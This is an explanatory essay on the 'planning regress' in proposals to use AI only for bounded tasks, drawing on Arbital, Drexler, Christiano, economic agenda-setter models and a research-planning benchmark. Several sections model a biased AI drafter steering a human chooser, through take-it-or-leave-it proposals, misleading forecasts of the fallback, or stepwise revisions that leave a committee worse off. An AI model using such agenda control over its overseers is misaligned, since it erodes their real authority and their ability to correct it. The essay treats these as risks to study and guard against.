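# The planning regress when bounded AI tasks are used to write the plan itself

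## What is a bounded task, and who plans the sequence?

The planning regress is a problem for one family of proposals about how people might use very capable artificial intelligence safely. In these proposals, people never give an AI a large, open-ended aim. They give it bounded tasks, which are jobs that each come to an end. People choose and order these tasks into a plan, whose purpose is a large outcome that no single task achieves. If they ask an AI to write the plan as well, the AI appears to take over the part of the work that the proposals reserve for people. Splitting the plan-writing into smaller bounded tasks seems to leave the same problem, because somebody or something has to arrange those tasks too.

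Much of the vocabulary comes from Arbital, an explanatory website. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote at length there in the mid-2010s about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Goals that come to an end

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible using limited effort, within a limited region and a limited time. The most important condition is "as fully as possible", which means that a bounded task has a point past which extra effort gains nothing. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fails the definition because more effort always yields a better result and the goal covers every paperclip anywhere, now or later.

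Some goals look bounded but are not. The standard illustration is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fills a cauldron and keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Soares (2017) used the same example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google. Suppose the broomstick has a deadline of 1 p.m. and a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that gives 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise. At first, this goal seems bounded because the cauldron takes up little space, nothing after 1 p.m. counts, and no outcome can score above 1.

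But the broomstick in the example maximises *expected* utility. It picks the policy, or complete course of action, with the highest average score once each outcome is weighted by its probability. When the only scores are 1 and 0, that average is simply the probability of success. Writing π for a policy:

E[U | π] = P(cauldron at least 90% full by 1 p.m. | π)

That probability never reaches 1, because a careful reasoner leaves some room for error in any claim about the world, a principle statisticians call Cromwell's rule. The broomstick's camera may have failed, or a memory fault may have produced a false record of a full cauldron. Suppose, for illustration, that the broomstick sees water at the brim and puts the probability at 99.9%. Another bucket might raise that to 99.91%. In general, there is a series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each taking more effort than the one before and each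 with a slightly higher expected utility. A maximiser always prefers the next policy in the series, so it stops only when it can exert no more effort.

We can keep the scoring but change the decision rule so that any policy with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95 is acceptable and no acceptable policy ranks above another. Filling the cauldron once scores 99.9%, which passes easily, so the broomstick can do that and stop. Arbital accepts this version, with a little caution, as a real task.

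The broomstick *can* stop, but it may not. Flooding the workshop also meets the 95% threshold, and the rule doesn't penalise it. Nor does the rule forbid the broomstick to wreck the world at five past one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, describes a worse case, in which an agent that accepts anything good enough rewrites itself as a maximiser because that is good enough too. He lists "mild optimisation" as an open research problem. This means doing a job reasonably well without straining for the last fraction of a per cent, and continuing to work that way. Even an AI with a perfectly bounded goal might still contain a routine that improves memory efficiency as far as possible.

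So the definition covers what a goal rewards but leaves open much of how the AI behaves while pursuing it. It also allows more autonomy than the word "task" suggests, since an agent may work quite independently until the job is done. One commenter under the Arbital page at first took "task AI" to mean a system that does not act on its own. These are serious engineering problems, but the planning regress does not depend on them and arises even if every task ends exactly when it should.

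### Genies, oracles and sovereigns

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of orders from people, each of limited scope. The older name for such a system is a "genie", from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's three main types of AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. An oracle only answers questions. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

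The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not sharp. Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns, and that each of the three types could more or less emulate the others. Arbital's *Oracle* classes oracles as genies, which makes sense if answering a question counts as a task. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts the AI's actions but not the subject of the questions, so a user may ask it "What should we do next?"

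On Grace's reading, the types differ in how much say people keep while the machine is running. She treats human oversight and a machine's own goal-directedness as rough substitutes, so a machine has less need to direct itself when people direct it more.

Yudkowsky argued for building a genie before a sovereign because a genie can consult its user before and during a job and needs only enough power for that job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie's instructions are also easier to get right. Specifying "cure cancer" so that the AI doesn't kill patients or cause other disasters along the way is hard, but plausibly easier than giving it a full account of everything people value. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the hoped-for gain as never running a dangerous search, rather than running it and making sure it returns the right answer. He concedes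 there that more power is useful for nearly any job, so designers would have to suppress the pull towards it throughout the system.

He did not think any of this made the problem easy. Arbital describes the change as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also has the drawback of moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders faces temptation for as long as it is in use, whereas a sovereign's makers face temptation mainly while they are building it.

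### Why one task is rarely enough

A bounded task need not be small. Yudkowsky's stock example is to paint every car on Earth pink. By the same standard, "rid this country of malaria within ten years, with probability at least 95%" is a bounded task, because it has a place, a deadline and a threshold. But handing that whole task to an AI would remove most of the reasons for preferring bounded tasks. The people giving the order would have to specify in advance everything that a decade of public health work must not do to the population. The AI would need enough power to run a national campaign. People would no longer have a break between jobs in which to review the results and reconsider. The safety advantages belong to tasks that are small enough for people to describe and inspect, and a single task of that size seldom achieves anything large.

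Arbital's *Pivotal act* shows the same gap in its search for single tasks with enormous consequences. Its safest candidate is an oracle that produces only machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people picked beforehand, but nobody has an obvious way to save the world with those proofs. A far more powerful candidate is a genie that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. Another candidate is explicitly a chain, in which a limited AI designs nanotechnology that then gives its operators a route to something else, such as enhancing human intelligence. Although the page is looking for the most that one task could do, its better candidates still need somebody who knows what to do afterwards.

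In a more ordinary case, the health agency of an island country wants to eliminate malaria within ten years. It has a capable AI that accepts bounded tasks, and it expects to give it about 20. One is to model where mosquitoes will breed in each district during the coming wet season. Another is to design a trial that compares two insecticides for bed nets. A third is to schedule a year's deliveries of drugs and test kits to the clinics. Each task ends with a document the agency can read, such as a map, a protocol or a timetable.

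None of these tasks eliminates malaria alone, but all 20 together might, if they are the right tasks and come in a workable order. The agency needs the trial's results before it buys nets for the whole island. A mosquito model is little use if the spraying crews go out three years later. If the agency clears the northern districts and neglects the ports, travellers may bring the infection back. These connections are part of the plan rather than of any single task.

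### Who was to do the planning

On Yudkowsky's original account, the agency would work all this out for itself. He says this most clearly in a discussion with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the comments under the Arbital page on task-directed AI. They were trying to distinguish a genie from an AI that acts on its own predictions of what people would approve. Yudkowsky explained that a genie is not trying to forecast the distant future: "that part is up to the humans". The programmers select short-term goals and the genie carries them out, which he said will be good if the programmers have successfully linked those goals to the long-term outcomes.

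That "if" leaves all of the strategy to people. The discussion soon turned to whether an AI could predict the instructions instead of waiting for them. In a reply dated 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) was still defending the presence of actual people at the critical moments.

He also sketched how the arrangement would run from day to day. The AI receives a short-term objective, looks for a conservative way to meet it, and describes its intended steps and their probable consequences. People check the description before the AI goes ahead, then observe the results and file more requests. So the AI does plan within each task. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* deals with this inner planning and separates the AI's ability to generate an acceptable way of doing the job from the user's ability to verify that it is acceptable. The planning regress concerns the outer plan, the agency's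 ordered list of 20 tasks, but the same separation is useful there.

Such a list involves four roles. The *drafter* writes a candidate plan. The *evaluator* assesses it before anyone carries it out. The *chooser* has the right to adopt or reject it, and an *executor* carries out a task in it. A person or system can fill more than one role, or share a role with others. In Yudkowsky's arrangement, the agency's staff draft, evaluate and choose the malaria plan. The AI, the nurses and the spraying crews are executors.

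This is a demanding job for the drafter. The agency first has to pick its 20 tasks, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to do that from a pool of 60. Those 20 can then be put in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, though practical constraints rule out most of them. People can still plan without enumerating the options, and health officials have planned malaria campaigns for generations without AI, some of them successful. But the staff will consider only a minute part of what is possible, and their habits and experience will determine which part. Experience is a weaker guide than usual here, since some of the tasks on offer are ones that no health agency could have ordered before. People who have spent their careers without a fortnightly district-level mosquito forecast may not think of a sequence that relies on one.

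Christiano had already written that if a genie relies on people to find short-term steps towards long-term value, those people should be understood to be working with other genies. He called this a key fact and did not expect it to be controversial, though he warned that the human effort involved could become unmanageable. The health agency's staff may well miss the best sequence if they work alone, and they have a system that can already model the mosquitoes, design the trial and schedule the supplies. Asking it which 20 tasks to run, and in what order, is an obvious move and looks like a twenty-first task, whose output is a document of a few pages.

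## Does an AI that drafts the plan become the real planner?

The health agency's twenty-first task produces a document that the staff are free to discard, so formally they are still the planners. But judging by a simple count, the AI now seems to do most of the planning.

Suppose the AI can carry out 50 kinds of task, the plan has 20 steps, and any kind of task can fill any step. That allows 50²⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁴. We can measure how much choosing it takes to settle on one of them in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities:

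log₂(50²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 50 ≈ 113 bits

If the AI submits eight drafts and the agency picks one, the agency halves the possibilities three times, so it supplies 3 bits of the selection and the AI supplies the other 110. Picking from a thousand drafts would raise the agency's share only to 10 bits, and it would need about 10¹⁷ drafts to supply half. The same applies when people write the drafts. A minister who picks one of three papers written by officials supplies less than two bits.

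The count overstates the drafter's position, because the agency also contributed a goal. It asked for a plan that eliminates malaria within ten years, stays within the budget and moves nobody from their home. Suppose, for illustration, that one sequence in 2⁹⁰ would achieve this. Then the instruction accounts for 90 of the 113 bits, leaving 23 to the drafter. Similarly, a satnav picks one route out of millions to a destination the driver has set. But the agency can claim those 90 bits only if its instruction captures what it wants and the agency can tell whether a draft complies.

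A count of bits also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. Swapping two delivery timetables takes one bit, and so does deciding whether to clear the ports or the northern districts first, though the second choice may determine whether the campaign works at all. The agency's 3 bits could be the ones that matter most if the eight drafts are real alternatives, but they matter very little if the drafts are all versions of the same idea.

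The count is least informative about vetoes. An agency that rejects one draft in a hundred supplies about 0.08 bits per decision. But a drafter that can predict what the agency will reject has no reason to submit it, so an unused veto may still affect every plan. The size of this effect depends on what the agency knows and what happens after a rejection, both of which economists have modelled.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

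Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In companies, different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, and top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them.

In their model, a principal (here, the agency) and an agent (here, the drafter) face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and the agent does so with probability e, and either can raise that probability by working harder. A principal who knows the values takes her favourite project, worth B. If only the agent knows them, he recommends his own favourite,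 which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how far their interests agree and lies between 0 and 1. Since αB is better than nothing, she approves. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of learning

Suppose the agency has a 10% chance of finding its own best plan, the AI has a 95% chance of finding its own favourite, and α is 0.8. Then the agency approves the AI's favourite 85.5% of the time and uses its own judgement 10% of the time. It has given up nearly all of its real authority, but with B at 100, its expected payoff before the cost of learning is 78.4, compared with 10 without the AI.

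The effect on the agency's habits is more worrying. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit of probability. This is 84 with a poor drafter that finds its favourite only 20% of the time, but 24 with the 95% drafter, so the agency has much less reason to study plans for itself. Studying less is a sensible response to a good drafter, but an agency that has stopped studying plans would find it hard to notice if α falls.

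Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload and urgency. One example is the external member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis is finished and then usually has to accept it. A health agency that starts thinking about malaria strategy when the draft arrives is in a similar position. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate may prefer to keep a principal ignorant if their aims differ enough.

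The human subordinates in the model have perks and careers to think about, which an AI does not. The argument still applies to an AI if its drafts consistently lean towards something the agency would not have chosen. For instance, training might bias an AI towards plans whose results are easy to measure.

The model has two important exceptions. First, rubber-stamping makes sense only while the agent's favourite project is better than nothing for the principal. An agency with good reason to think otherwise should reject the drafts unread. The principal in the model knows α, but people using a new AI system may have only a rough idea of it. Second, Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed principal can have some leverage. If one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules it out. This works only if she can check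 the evidence.

### Take it or leave it

A drafter can have power even when the chooser knows everything. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials, such as school superintendents, who propose a budget that local voters can accept or reject but not amend. If the voters reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Everyone in the model knows the fallback, and the officials know what the voters want.

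The malaria plan fits the same model if we reduce it to one number, the change in hundreds of villages sprayed each year. The status quo is 0. The agency's ideal is 4, and it prefers plans closer to 4. The drafter's ideal, the point its drafts lean towards, is 10.

The agency would reject a draft at 10, because that is 6 away from its ideal and the status quo is only 4 away. It will accept anything from 0 to 8 if, as in Romer and Rosenthal, a tie goes to the proposal. So the drafter proposes 8, and it passes. The agency gets twice the increase it wanted and is no better off than under the status quo. Even so, having a veto lowered the result from 10 to 8 although the agency never used it, and the count in bits leaves out this effect.

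In general, with the status quo at s, the chooser's ideal at c and the drafter's ideal at d, where s < c < d, the result is the smaller of d and 2c − s, so it can depend heavily on s. If spraying will collapse without a new plan, so that the status quo is really −3, the agency will accept anything up to 11 and the drafter gets its ideal of 10. If the status quo is 3, the drafter can get no further than 5. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd-sounding conclusion that voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because voters with a tolerable fallback are harder to threaten.

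This gives the agency a reason to write its own plan before it sees the AI's. A mediocre staff plan at 3 limits even a brilliant drafter to 5, provided the agency really would carry out the staff plan. The staff plan can have this effect even if it is never used.

School budgets offer some evidence for the model. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied a rule change in Oregon. Before 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms, which sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. But not all officials behave as the model assumes. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 New York school districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers,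 while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted.

Oregon's voters could look up their fallback in the law, but the malaria agency has to forecast its own, and the obvious system to ask is the one that wrote the plan. If the agency believes a forecast of −3 when the true fallback is 0, it will approve a draft at 10, which leaves it worse off than doing nothing. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) analyses the case in which only the proposer knows for certain what follows a rejection. Each proposal then gives voters a clue about the fallback, and an optimal proposer takes into account what they will infer. The agency would do better to get its forecast from a source other than the system that drafted the plan.

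### A second drafter

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that only one party could make proposals, and left open whether competition for that position would remove its power. To see when it would, suppose that in our example two AIs submit drafts, each can revise its draft in reply to the other, and the agency takes whichever option is closest to 4.

If the new drafter's ideal is 9, the draft at 8 can persist. The new drafter could beat it by submitting 7, but has no reason to, because 7 is further from its ideal. Adding 20 more drafters with ideals at 8 or above would not help the agency unless one of them happened to submit something more moderate than it needed to. This is a concern for anyone seeking a second opinion from another copy of the same AI, or from a different AI with similar training, since either may well lean the same way as the first.

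A drafter with an ideal of −2 has an incentive to compete. It can answer the original drafter's 8 with 1, which is 3 away from the agency's ideal of 4, while 8 is 4 away. The original drafter can then propose 6, the newcomer 3, and the original drafter 4.5. Each proposal improves the result for the drafter who makes it, and the drafts converge on 4.

The replies matter as much as the opposing biases. If the agency had stopped after the newcomer's opening draft, it would have got 1. A shrewder newcomer would have opened at 0.1, leaving the agency barely better off than under the status quo.

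*A model of expertise* (2001) describes a similar pattern for advice rather than proposals. A decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is always beneficial if their biases are opposed, but never if their biases run in the same direction. If opposed experts can also rebut each other, an extended debate may bring out everything they know. Both models suggest that an agency should choose rival drafters for their different biases. But the agency still has to place each draft correctly on the line, and competition won't help if it mistakes a 7 for a 4.

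So far the agency has acted as one person, but in practice a committee may choose the plan and vote on revisions, which gives the drafter another way to influence it. Suppose three regional officers vote by majority on a budget of $9 million, which currently gives each region $3 million. The drafter is biased towards a central surveillance system. It proposes $4 million, $4 million and nothing for the three regions, with $1 million for the central system, and the two officers who gain approve it. The next revision gives the regions $5 million, nothing and $1 million, with $3 million for the central system. The third gives them nothing, $1 million and $2 million, with $6 million for the central system. Two officers gain at every vote, yet after three votes every region has less than it started with.

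Foresight is not enough to ensure that officers refuse the opening offer. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) proved that the proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone), whatever the initial fallback. This holds even though the voters are sophisticated and the proposer cannot commit to what it will propose later. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many rich settings, including problems of dividing money. A single chooser on our line is safer, because she never approves a revision that takes her further from 4.

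### Excellent options

K. Eric Drexler, who worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was much less worried about losing control to a capable drafter. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", he wrote, so people can benefit from the AI's competence and still choose for themselves.

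Drexler accepted that speed will favour direct AI control in some areas, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he argued that strategy usually leaves people time to choose, even when the plan itself calls for fast responses. US nuclear strategy provides for a very swift counterstrike, yet American officials have planned and revised it over decades. In an emergency, a leader could look through a list of excellent options and quickly choose one by instinct. Adopting a strategy also need not commit anyone for long, since people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances change. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forcibly removed them.

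The menu he had in mind would use a Pareto criterion rather than rank plans by a single score. This criterion drops a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The agency might see a cheap, slow plan beside a fast, expensive one and decide for itself how much speed is worth.

Drexler seems right about time. Malaria elimination takes years, so a month spent on the draft is a short delay. The agency can use that month to study the problem, write its own fallback plan and let rival drafters reply to each other, which would all help bring the result closer to 4. The quick choice by instinct is harder to defend. It resembles the urgent decisions in which Aghion and Tirole expect real authority to pass to the subordinate. Drexler's officials keep their formal authority, but they may not keep real authority. His point about revision can also count against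 him, since a committee may lose more control through a series of revisions than through a single vote.

The menu's value depends on which options are on it. If they are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the agency gets exactly what it wants, but if they are 7, 8 and 9, it gets 7. A Pareto criterion does not settle which options appear, because too many plans pass. If a million plans have independent random scores on five criteria, well over a thousand pass, so somebody still has to pick the eight that the agency will see.

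Even a self-interested drafter may have a reason to offer a wide menu. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who is unsure of the other side's ideal, so any single proposal risks a veto. Under reasonable conditions, the proposer does best by letting the other side choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. In the malaria example, that menu runs from 0 to 10 and the agency takes 4, so the proposer loses most of its bargaining power.

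This is encouraging for Drexler, but it depends on the proposer not knowing the agency's ideal. He also recommends giving AI systems strong predictive models of what people approve and disapprove of, to help them produce acceptable designs. A drafter with a good enough model of the agency would know that its ideal was 4, and could go back to offering only 8.

His better defence is that the drafter need not have an ideal of its own. He argues that developers can build advisers that have no stake in whether people accept their advice. If they succeed, the agency may still give up most of the detailed selection, but only as a driver following directions gives up choosing the turns.

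### Holding the executor fixed

None of these models shows how much a good plan helps when the executors are already very capable. Perhaps any sensible plan would do. One could test this by varying the planner while keeping the executor fixed, which is roughly what *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did with AI research.

They built eight open-ended machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. A Researcher decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but cannot run any experiment code. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and has no information about whether the Researcher is a person or an AI. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, spread over at most 120 hours.

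Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to first spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same Coder and the same budget, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Then 20 AI models took the Researcher's place, each making six attempts per problem.

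The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach some score and an AI needs 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 in the Researcher's role, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20, scored 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between the eight problems. The Coder was the same throughout, so the roughly 85-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5 comes from choosing and interpreting experiments better. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so recent progress has come more from reaching a given result sooner than from reaching a much better one.

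The planners never saw the code, which might have held them back. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both the planning and the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it achieved through the Coder, so separating planning from execution caused no measurable loss in this kind of work.

The planning was fairly modest. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component new to the literature in 540 final submissions from 18 of the AI models, and the human experts produced none either. The better planners mostly combined and adapted known methods, and the count of 50²⁰ sequences also describes planning of this kind. The strongest humans were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. They began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1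 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

*TasteVal* has no chooser in the agency's sense. A monitor checks that each experiment follows the rules, but nobody compares whole plans and picks one. Every Researcher also works towards the same score, so there is no built-in gap like the one between 4 and 10. The results are good evidence that the drafter's ability matters, but they don't show what a biased drafter could get past a human chooser.

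Jaffe and Sherburn's results give a rough idea of how much the goal contributes. In "messy" versions of four of the problems, they told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. If the drops are real, an exact definition of success roughly doubled the planner's efficiency, and people had supplied that definition in the ordinary version.

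People also chose the eight problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more of this earlier stage. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The AI agents fell well short of the human communities, though they did better on broad directions than on concrete approaches. But the test scores proposals by how closely they resemble the published research, so a proposal better than anything published that year would have scored badly.

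## Does splitting plan-writing into smaller tasks only call for another planner?

Suppose the health agency decides that an AI which drafts the whole malaria plan has too much say in it. The agency could break the plan-writing into bounded tasks, as it did with the campaign. One AI ranks the districts by risk, another estimates what each method of control would cost there, and another works out which steps have to wait for others. Each produces a short document and stops, so no AI writes the plan. But somebody had to decide which documents to ask for, and somebody still has to turn them into a plan.

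### The argument step by step

The planning regress turns this complaint into a general argument:

1. Some outcomes are too large for any single bounded task that people can describe and inspect, so reaching them takes many tasks.
2. Most selections and orderings of tasks would fail, so something has to select and order them with the outcome in view.
3. People can try to split this selecting and ordering into smaller bounded tasks.
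4. The smaller tasks also have to be the right ones in a workable order, so something has to select and order those with the outcome in view.
5. That is planning again, and splitting it up as well only brings back step 4.

Splitting alone therefore never gets rid of planning. However often the agency splits the work, some planning remains unsplit, and if it kept splitting forever, it would never start spraying villages.

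This conclusion doesn't show that the remaining planning is as hard as the original, or that an AI has to do it. A person might do it, or an unbounded planner, meaning one that is free to consider any means to the outcome, even if its computing time is limited. Several small planners might share the work, as in some proposed recursive schemes, or an AI might write the plan while somebody else judges it. A fixed procedure that somebody designed once might also do the work, without anyone planning when it runs.

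The fixed procedure shows that the phrase "with the outcome in view" is ambiguous. Suppose the agency has a standing rule to rank the districts every January by last year's cases and spray from the top of the list until the money runs out. This rule selects and orders tasks, yet the clerk who applies it need not know that the aim is to eliminate malaria. Whoever wrote the rule had the outcome in view, perhaps 20 years ago. So step 4 may be true if we include the writing of the rule, but false if we consider only what happens this January. But the rule covers only what its author thought of. If the author forgot that travellers bring malaria in through the ports, the clerk will neglect the ports every year.

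### Two senses of "bounded"

The word "bounded" can describe either the work of writing a plan or what the plan proposes, and these can come apart completely.

Writing a plan easily meets Arbital's definition of a bounded task. The agency asks for one document of at most 12 pages, within a week, and will accept any draft its reviewers score at 7 out of 10 or better. Once a draft passes, further effort gains nothing. A single AI can write the whole plan, so the planning ends without being split into smaller tasks.

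None of this restricts what the 12-page draft can propose. It might propose releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population by itself. The mosquitoes could reach the mainland, and the agency would have no easy way to undo the release. Although the drafting finished on Friday, the plan's effects could continue across a continent for decades. The good-enough threshold doesn't rule out such a plan.

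The agency could respond by accepting only plans made up of approved kinds of bounded task. That would rule out the gene drive, provided that releasing one is not on the approved list. But steps that are harmless individually can still be harmful in combination. Suppose the plan includes a model of how people travel between districts, a design for a health card, a staffing timetable for roadside checkpoints and a draft regulation on entering cleared areas. Each task ends in a document that the staff can read and approve. Together they give the government a system for controlling movement, which nobody asked for and which might stay in place after the malaria is gone. The agency wanted a plan because bounded tasks can achieve more together than any of them does alone, but they can also do more harm together.

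A drafter that works for only one week can therefore still be an unbounded planner. The plan-writing will end whether or not the agency splits it up, so the reason to split it is to prevent any one system from choosing freely among all the means to the outcome. Splitting achieves this only if whatever arranges the pieces doesn't get the same freedom.

### The cost in human decisions

People could keep that freedom for themselves by doing the arranging at every level. In his discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano objected that this might take an impossible amount of work. A genie needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision, and those people will want to consult AI systems to decide well. If those systems also need people for such decisions, those people will want to consult further systems, and so on. Christiano expected the effort could grow exponentially, rather than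 just by a large multiple such as 100.

Suppose each decision takes 10 consultations and each consultation raises one new decision for people. Four levels down, the total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 decisions

At half an hour per decision, settling the single question at the top would take one person about three years of full-time work. A fifth level would bring the total to 111,111 decisions and about 30 years.

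The figure is very sensitive to the assumptions. With two consultations per decision instead of 10, four levels produce only 31 decisions. The number of decisions also grows only when a consultation needs planning of its own, and many don't. For example, nobody has to set a long-term strategy to give the agency a forecast of mosquito numbers in a district. So Christiano's objection is strongest against the proposal to split the planning itself, since that work is the most likely to produce consultations that need further planning.

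Christiano's remedy was to have the AI predict most of the human decisions. He described a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person with some small probability and otherwise acts on its guess of what the person would have said. If it consults people one time in 20, each human decision leads to half of another on average. The expected total over four levels is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or slightly under two decisions instead of 11,111. The total stays below two however many levels there are.

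This solves the problem of cost, but the arrangement of the tasks now depends mostly on an AI's predictions. Yudkowsky doubted that the genies people ought to build would make reliable predictions at the most critical moments. He also described how reasonable predictions could add up to a disaster. Suppose that in the malaria campaign, a person would ask "Has anyone checked the ports?" in about one of every 100 rounds of instructions. An AI that always predicts the most likely response would be right about 99% of the time but would never ask this important question. If the rounds are independent, real people would have about a 63% chance of asking it at least once in 100 rounds.

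Christiano answered the general worry by saying that most mistakes in predicting people would be harmless and temporary. That seems plausible for a badly timed delivery, but less so for a plan that nobody revisits for several years.

### Building a component and composing a programme

Drexler argues in Section 8.6 of his report that when a task is bounded, the work of designing and tuning an AI to do it can be bounded too, and that adding levels doesn't change this. Designing a translation system with given machines in an acceptably short time requires no open-ended activity in the world, and neither does designing the system that designs it, or the system that designs that one. If this is right, people can add as many levels of such tasks as they like without needing an open-ended agent at the top.

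The claim depends on conditions that Drexler gives in the same chapter. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the scoring should also penalise resource use and unintended effects on people. Distant and long-term effects then contribute nothing to the score, so the system is not optimised to produce them. Under these conditions, strong optimisation restricts a system's abilities rather than extending them. Drexler compares this to vehicles, where a racing car is no use for moving a busload of people and no bus will break a speed record. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not be able to plan a vehicle's route, because the extra ability would use resources without improving the score.

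This works well for components. The design process produces a system that itself has a bounded job, so both senses of "bounded" apply. If the agency asks an AI to build a tool for scheduling drug deliveries, the task of building it ends, and so does each job the tool will do.

A ten-year malaria programme is different in at least three ways. First, its distant and long-term effects are the objective, so a score that ignored them would be useless for choosing a plan. Second, it is hard to say what knowledge would count as off-task. Shipping routes, fishing seasons and local elections have no place in a translation system, but they could all matter to eliminating malaria. A planner with all the relevant knowledge would have most of what it needed to devise some very strange plans. Third, the agency will see only one full run of its plan, whereas designers can test a component on many examples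 and revise it. Drexler's own picture of AI development includes training against task-specific measures and revision in the light of results.

The agency could try to restore the conditions by scoring the plan as a document. Reviewers might give marks for a complete budget, a consistent timetable and a clear account of the risks. Distant effects would then earn no marks, as Drexler requires, but a plan could get full marks and still fail to reduce malaria. If the reviewers also give marks for the predicted effect on malaria, the objective includes the distant future again.

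Section 8.6 still eases one possible worry about the regress, because it gives good reason to think that nothing becomes more open-ended simply because an AI builds the tools that build the planning tools. The difficulty comes from the final plan's subject and is there from the start. Drexler also expected people's role in AI development to shift from technical work towards describing tasks in general terms and evaluating performance. In that case, the designers would still be choosing components to serve an aim that people had supplied.

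### When a regress is a problem

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) used a regress of this kind to attack the view that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of planning came before it. Planning can itself be shrewd or silly. If shrewd planning has to get its shrewdness from earlier planning, and that from planning earlier still, the series never starts. Ryle concluded that the view was absurd and that an action can be intelligent without prior planning to steer it.

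Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, objected that an infinite regress does not by itself refute a theory. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Nobody rejects common knowledge for that reason, and theorists can define it without mentioning infinity. For Mongin, a regress of decisions is harmless if, from some level on, going up another level always leads to the same decision.

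For example, the agency decides to spend a week on planning. It then asks whether a week is a sensible amount of time, and concludes that it is. It asks whether it settled that question sensibly, and still arrives at a week. If every later question would also lead back to a week, the agency can stop asking.

A regress may be damaging for reasons other than its length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* discusses theories that have a separate fault, such as a contradiction, that the regress reveals. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that some regresses can be judged vicious only by weighing overall drawbacks against benefits.

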